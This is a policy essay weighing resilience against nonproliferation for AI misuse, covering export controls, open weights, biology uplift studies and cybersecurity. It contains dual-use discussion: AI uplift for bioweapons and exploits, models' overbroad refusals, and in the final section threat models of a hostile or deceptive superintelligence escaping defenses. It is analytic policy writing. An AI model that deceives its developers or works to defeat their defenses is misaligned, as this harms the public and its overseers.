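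The order had all three features Narayanan and Kapoor describe. Officials acted on a possible attack, customers around the world lost a product they were using lawfully, and a department imposed the ban by letter, without notice or public comment. But a senior White House official, quoted in IAPP's *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic*, called the controls a last resort after hours of asking the company to cooperate. David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, said the bypass could make a cyber weapon usable.

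The evidence suggests that the order kept little from attackers. Anthropic found that every model it tested could produce the same exploit demonstration, including its own much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7. Anthropic had an interest in this finding, but nearly 80 cybersecurity executives and experts also asked the government to lift the restrictions. R Street Institute's *Model Panic* asks whether restricting one provider controls a capability or only determines who can use it easily. The partners using Mythos 5 for defense depended on one company, so a single letter cut off their access for two weeks.

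Z.ai released GLM-5.2 the day after the order and advertised that any business could download it across borders. Lawfare treats the announcement as a response to the order, although Z.ai must have trained the model well before then. Anthropic had obeyed within hours, while a competitor not subject to the order gained a selling point, so in this case, at least, the control was both stifling and easy to get around.

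Some evidence also supports the worry about concentrated power. Between June 26 and June 30, use of Mythos 5 depended on a government list, and OpenAI limited its new GPT-5.6 to a small group of vetted partners at the government's request. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, approved of extensive testing but objected to "the government picking the customers." Stimson Center's *We Can’t Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026) warns that such controls could strengthen a few companies and agencies while doing little about the weaknesses attackers exploit. R Street notes that the administration was already in a dispute with Anthropic, which had refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance or autonomous weapons.

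The evidence on escalation is mixed. The government went from voluntary testing to a worldwide ban in ten days, roughly as Narayanan and Kapoor feared, and then withdrew the ban. Anthropic promised federal evaluators early access to future models, which is much closer to what Narayanan and Kapoor accept. But R Street points out that any later administration could use the same kind of letter against a company it dislikes.

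A badly designed control is weak evidence of how a well-designed one would work. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) objected to the order but agreed that the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a transparent process set out in law. The company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had recently called for outside assessment and protection against political favoritism. Such a law would not bypass normal government, but it would still restrict companies for what their customers might do.

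### The debate over limiting open weights

The June order concerned closed models, but by July the American industry was also campaigning against a ban on open weights. Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), a joint letter dated July 24, compares open models to the open-source software behind most of the internet. CEPA's *America's AI Advantage Depends on Competition and Compute* lists Nvidia, Meta and IBM among more than 25 signatories, and OpenAI joined days later. Many signatories profit from wide use of open models. But OpenAI had favored licensing frontier developers in 2023, so its signature is some evidence against the idea that leading companies always want rules that shut out competitors. Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026) argues that rules penalizing open models would favor closed ones at home and let other countries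 lead in open models.

Wide access also gives power to criminals, who may use a published model sooner than a hospital does. Repressive governments are a different problem. In its position on open weights, Anthropic worries that such governments will use powerful models for military superiority or repression, and considers it irrelevant whether those models are open. It suggests that the most dangerous model might be trained in secret for the Chinese military, which a ban on open weights would not stop.

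China, the source of the leading open models, is considering its own restrictions. In *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models*, Cheung and Wang (2026) describe an emerging system where companies could release basic models freely, frontier models would go through a security review, and the most sensitive models would stay in the country. On October 16 the government published a draft revision of its export-control list. According to Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026), 23 of the 40 additions concern AI, and the draft would prohibit exports of core technology from large models trained on key sensitive national data. In *A Closing Door on Open Weights?*, published that month, the Washington think tank CNAS (2026) saw a potential shift in Beijing's longtime support for open-weight models.

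Beijing's motives have more to do with national security and its rivalry with Washington than with terrorists. The draft could still slow the spread of dangerous capabilities, because it covers the overseas deployment of models that contain restricted technology. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the draft exempts access through programming interfaces, so foreigners could still pay to use a model on a Chinese company's servers. If Beijing adopts the draft and applies it to frontier weights, attackers abroad would lose their main source of new free models. Foreign hospitals, researchers and small companies would lose it too, and would then have to buy access from a few suppliers that could cut them off, as Anthropic did to its customers in June.

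## Whether defenses outside the model are enough

In a March 2024 post in their newsletter, now called AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan and Kapoor argued that most defenses against misuse should be placed where an attack reaches its target. Their example was phishing, in which an attacker sends an email to trick someone into opening a harmful link or attachment. In their small tests, language models wrote persuasive phishing emails tailored to a particular person.

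The model receives only a request for an email, such as one that tells an employee about an urgent deadline and asks them to open a document. Managers send emails like that every day. The harmful part is the document, and only the attacker knows what it contains. If malicious and ordinary requests look the same, a model that refuses half of the malicious ones will also refuse half of the ordinary ones. It can block the attack completely only by refusing to write ordinary email. Strengthening the model's safeguards doesn't help, because the attacker doesn't have to get around them.

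Defenses further downstream can use more information. An email scanner can inspect the attachment, a browser can warn about a malicious website, and an operating system can block unauthorized access. All of them work whether a person or a model wrote the email. Narayanan and Kapoor also list security training, which may be the weakest of these defenses. In a study of 12,511 participants at an American financial technology firm, training did not significantly change how many people clicked on phishing links.

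### When safeguards inside a model can work

Narayanan and Kapoor make exceptions for sexual images of children and copyrighted text that a model has memorized. They originally included intimate images made without consent, but withdrew that example because a model can't determine whether the person shown has agreed. They still think it's worthwhile for a model to refuse to make any nude images, since this restricts users much less than refusing to write any email.

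Cullen O'Keefe, a lawyer who works on AI policy, replied that safety is sometimes a model property. On this view, some safeguards belong in the model and others in the system around it, and blanket statements that exclude either are unhelpful. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that training a model to refuse can slow down casual attackers, but they don't think it can be the main defense.

Biology is a harder case than phishing. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that most of a bioterrorist's questions would be about ordinary biology, so a model could avoid any risk of helping only by refusing all bioengineering requests. Anthropic's experience partly supports this, because its original safeguards for Claude Fable 5 were too broad, but it could narrow them a great deal without dropping them. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), the safeguards triggered in less than 5 percent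 of sessions on average but sometimes caught harmless requests. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*, reports that the company cut the model's biology blocks by about 85 percent that August to reduce such errors. It still barred work in virology and toxicology that could serve both research and weapons.

Developers can also leave dangerous knowledge out of a model's training data, the method studied in *Deep Ignorance* (2025). Christ Church, Oxford, reports that the filtered model resisted later training on up to 25,000 papers on biothreat topics, and that the method was over ten times more effective than earlier ones. That supports O'Keefe, because the safeguard stays in the model after its developer publishes the weights. But filtering makes the model less useful to legitimate virologists, and it wouldn't work against phishing, which requires only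 the ability to write a good email.

Another option is to supply the missing context. Narayanan and Kapoor oppose giving models extensive access to users' personal information, because attackers could then steal it. *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (2025) proposes giving sensitive answers only to verified users. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes a similar policy, under which organizations doing biomedical or cybersecurity research can apply for access to the less restricted Mythos. Verification establishes who the customer is but not what they will do with each answer, and it works only if the developer keeps control of the model.

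Narayanan and Kapoor concede that closed models are easier to monitor. A developer can review hundreds of requests from one account, which is easier than judging each request as it arrives. It can also treat an actual attack as evidence of intent. The risk of losing an account or facing prosecution may also deter some people. In 2024, Narayanan and Kapoor thought developers had published too little to show how well monitoring worked. They suggested requiring anyone who hosts a model, open or closed, to monitor and report misuse. However, an attacker who runs a downloaded model privately would ignore such a rule.

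### Marginal risk and resilience

Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to judge a release by its marginal risk. This is the risk it adds to what existing models and other tools already make possible, taking existing defenses into account. In 2024 they reported that open models added little risk in automated searches for software flaws but substantial risk in creating intimate images without consent. The finding about software flaws predates open models that can build working exploits.

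Developers now use the idea too. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a small trial that compared Beam with Kimi K3 as an aid to novices planning a biological weapon. Reflection concluded that neither model gave material help. The result was not statistically significant, and the trial involved no laboratory work.

Assessing only the marginal risk of each release can miss a gradual increase. Suppose each of ten releases makes an attack 10 percent more likely to succeed than the release before it. Each increase may seem small, but together they multiply the chance of success by about 2.6. A regulator would therefore also need to compare each new model with a fixed starting point.

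In their 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor sort resilience measures into four groups:

- Protecting the foundations of democracy, such as a free press and fair labor markets.
- Building the capacity for good policy and technical defenses, through research funding, transparency rules, technical expertise in government and international cooperation.
- Preparing directly for harm, with early warning systems, defenses against known risks, incentives for defenders to adopt AI, incident reporting and legal protection for researchers and whistleblowers.
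- Dispersing control, through open model releases, competition, wide availability of AI for defense and several regulators in place of one.

They expect the first three to help whatever AI becomes, but concede that dispersing control could backfire with a superintelligence.

Some researchers who favor controls on compute also want more resilience. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024), which Lennart Heim coauthored, argues that controls on models become less feasible as training gets cheaper, and that societies need to adapt as well. It divides adaptation into avoidance, defense and remedy. Against phishing, a company could make its employees' contact details harder to find (avoidance), warn staff about suspicious emails (defense), and plant false documents on its servers so that stolen files are worth less (remedy).

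Bernardi and colleagues compare adapting to AI with climate policy, in which governments cut emissions and also prepare for the warming that happens anyway. They call adaptation a complement to controls, while Narayanan and Kapoor want it to be the main defense. A government could act on much of their advice without settling that disagreement.

### Biology

Narayanan and Kapoor say that information about making pathogens is already online, and that the harder steps are getting materials, doing the laboratory work and spreading the pathogen. They would screen orders for synthetic DNA, track access to dangerous materials and have trusted experts look for gaps.

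In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI could make up for a lack of laboratory skill. They recruited 153 people, mostly undergraduates, with little or no laboratory experience. They randomly assigned 77 to use the internet and the leading models of mid-2025, without the usual safety classifiers, and 76 to use the internet alone. Over eight weeks, both groups worked without guidance on tasks that together resemble building a virus from its genetic sequence.

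Four people in the AI group (5.2 percent) and five in the internet group (6.6 percent) completed the three core tasks, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The AI group did somewhat better at most individual tasks. In cell culture, for example, 68.8 percent succeeded, against 55.3 percent of the internet group, a difference just short of statistical significance. Hong and colleagues combined the tasks and estimated that AI made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62. Both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single model.

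These results only weakly support Narayanan and Kapoor. So few people finished that the trial had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The researchers also provided the laboratory and the materials, so the trial didn't test how hard those are to get.

The trial was also slow compared with the pace of AI development. A researcher who helped run it reports that a team of four worked on it for more than a year, and that four new frontier models came out while it was under way (METR, 2026). The researcher proposes running such trials about twice a year. That schedule suits closed models, because their developers can still tighten safeguards if a trial reveals a danger.

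Later work suggests that the models' mistakes held the participants back. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) and their colleagues at SecureBio and RAND reviewed the AI group's conversations and laboratory notebooks. In one task, 56 participants were originally coded as having chosen the right materials, and 12 of them (21 percent) succeeded. But according to the notebooks, only 29 had used the right materials and method, so the success rate among people with a sound plan could be as high as 41 percent. The models had often given incorrect advice, and 2026 models no longer make several of the same mistakes.

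Basic laboratory skill may also be a weaker barrier than Narayanan and Kapoor assume. In *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026) estimate that people can learn basic techniques in days or weeks, while expert judgment takes years, and argue that the simplest forms of misuse require only basic skills. Automation could further reduce the skill needed. In *Biosecurity for labs run by AI agents*, Turner (2026) describes a laboratory in Shanghai where AI agents turn written requests into experiments. People still built the laboratory, prepared its supplies and dealt with some equipment failures, and Turner notes that there is no evidence from this work that novices could do anything dangerous there.

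The evidence from computer-based work is more worrying. The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) cites early studies of planning that found little or no benefit from AI, but it also cites a 2026 study in which novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet. Brent and McKelvey had already concluded in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* (2025) that models could guide motivated users in developing biological weapons.

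By September 2026 Anthropic, a leading developer, had reached a similar view of its own model. Its *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 says the model could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known chemical or biological weapon. Anthropic judged, with some uncertainty, that the model could not replace the rare experts needed to develop a new one. Although this is a company's judgment rather than the result of a trial with novices, it weakens Narayanan and Kapoor's claim that bioterrorism is no more an AI risk than an internet risk. It also makes their recommended measures more urgent, since screening DNA orders and controlling materials could stop people whom AI has helped with everything else.

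### Cybersecurity

In their May 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor point out that automated tools have long found software flaws on a scale no person could match. Anyone could download these tools, but defenders had fuller access to their own systems and could use the tools to find and fix flaws first. Society dealt with earlier waves of attacks through better software, faster fixes and bug bounties (payments to people who report flaws). Narayanan and Kapoor admit that the transition was painful and for a time teenagers could take down leading websites.

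Project Glasswing, through which Anthropic gives its Mythos models to selected defenders, tests whether AI helps in the same way. Anthropic says the models have helped these defenders secure critical software. Its report supports the claim that AI is useful for defense, but Anthropic also makes the models. Narayanan and Kapoor call Glasswing "important but insufficient".

Glasswing also shows that downstream defense can depend on restricting access to a model. Its partners had time to fix their software because Anthropic did not release Mythos Preview to everyone. Here, the kind of short-run limit that Narayanan and Kapoor accept seems to have helped.

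Finding a flaw before attackers do doesn't protect anyone who hasn't installed the fix. Suppose a hospital takes 20 days to install a fix. It is safe if attackers need 30 days to learn how to exploit the flaw, but exposed for 19 days if they need only one. AI can shorten the attackers' time much more easily than the hospital's. In the Firefox test by Ament and colleagues, an open model turned published fixes into working attacks before users had received the fixes.

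The advantage that Narayanan and Kapoor describe goes mainly to organizations that can install fixes quickly. A school or a small clinic may have nobody to install them, and may not know which software its website runs on. Narayanan and Kapoor also worry about schools, hospitals, power grids and small government agencies, and want AI-assisted security testing and bug bounties to cover them.

### Who would pay for resilience

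Resilience needs money and cooperation from many institutions, and governments have so far supplied little of either. In their May 2026 essay, Narayanan and Kapoor themselves call the government's record on resilience "underwhelming" and say that even measures with broad support, such as transparency requirements and legal protection for safety research, have not led to concrete federal action. As a sign of progress on cybersecurity, they cite a letter from members of Congress asking for better coordination.

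Narayanan and Kapoor reply that resilience would still be far less burdensome than enforcing strict nonproliferation, and that better policymaking would also help with every later technology. They expect governments that don't invest in resilience to fall back on restrictions that are more onerous and less effective. This is a good argument for funding defenses, but hospitals would still lack them while Congress decides. A government that can't fund its defenses in time has more reason to value even the short delay that nonproliferation might provide.

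It is also unclear who should pay. Narayanan and Kapoor wrote in 2024 that downstream defenses impose "a great cost on the rest of society" and that developers, who profit from AI, should morally bear some of it. They knew of no legal tool to make developers do so. By 2026 they were arguing that resilience has the advantage of putting no costs on AI companies. That may make resilience easier to pass into law, but it leaves taxpayers and the organizations under attack to pay for it.

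### Defenses against a superintelligent adversary

The argument so far assumes human attackers. AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, a response to the 2025 essay, argues that ordinary defenses would fail against a hostile superintelligence. Its writers are forecasters who expect AI to start rapidly improving itself within two to ten years. They borrow computer scientist James Mickens's joke that a good password will probably protect you from ordinary criminals, but nothing will protect you from Mossad, the Israeli intelligence service.

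The AI Futures Project argues that ordinary security relies on defenders knowing which systems they can trust, on attackers having limited resources, and on the law surviving the attack. It argues that none of these conditions would hold against a superintelligence. Intelligence agencies secure their computers and still check whether their employees are spies, and the group reasons by analogy that developers have to make sure an AI system doesn't want to harm people. The group does see value in controls on AI systems close to human ability, mainly as a way to gain time.

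Narayanan and Kapoor's answer in the 2025 essay is that hardened infrastructure and better cybersecurity would protect against a misaligned system as well as a malicious person. Developers can also examine a system's internals and use other AI to detect deception. They call catastrophic misalignment a speculative risk, meaning that the true risk may be zero and that research could settle whether it is. Their example is the asteroid YR4, which astronomers gave about a 2 percent chance of hitting the Earth in 2032 until further measurements resolved the question. Nuclear war is not speculative in this sense, because more observation is unlikely to remove the uncertainty.

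The AI Futures Project rejects the distinction. Skilled forecasters have disagreed tenfold about the yearly risk of death from nuclear war, so estimates of that risk have no firm foundation either. In early 2020, some people dismissed a COVID pandemic as too speculative to prepare for. Narayanan and Kapoor do recommend some preparation, since most of their resilience measures are meant to help however AI develops. But a speculative risk isn't necessarily small, and new evidence can raise an estimate as well as lower it. In its September 2026 system card, Anthropic raised its estimate of catastrophic risk from misalignment from "very low" to "low", citing greater uncertainty after incidents involving its models in cybersecurity tests.

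Ordinary defenses such as secure software and backup power would make an attack harder for a system somewhat better than the best human hackers, but might make little difference against one far beyond them. Even in that case, the analogy with spies is mainly an argument for aligning AI systems. It supports nonproliferation only if having fewer developers makes alignment more likely, and a single developer that gets alignment wrong could cause a catastrophe.
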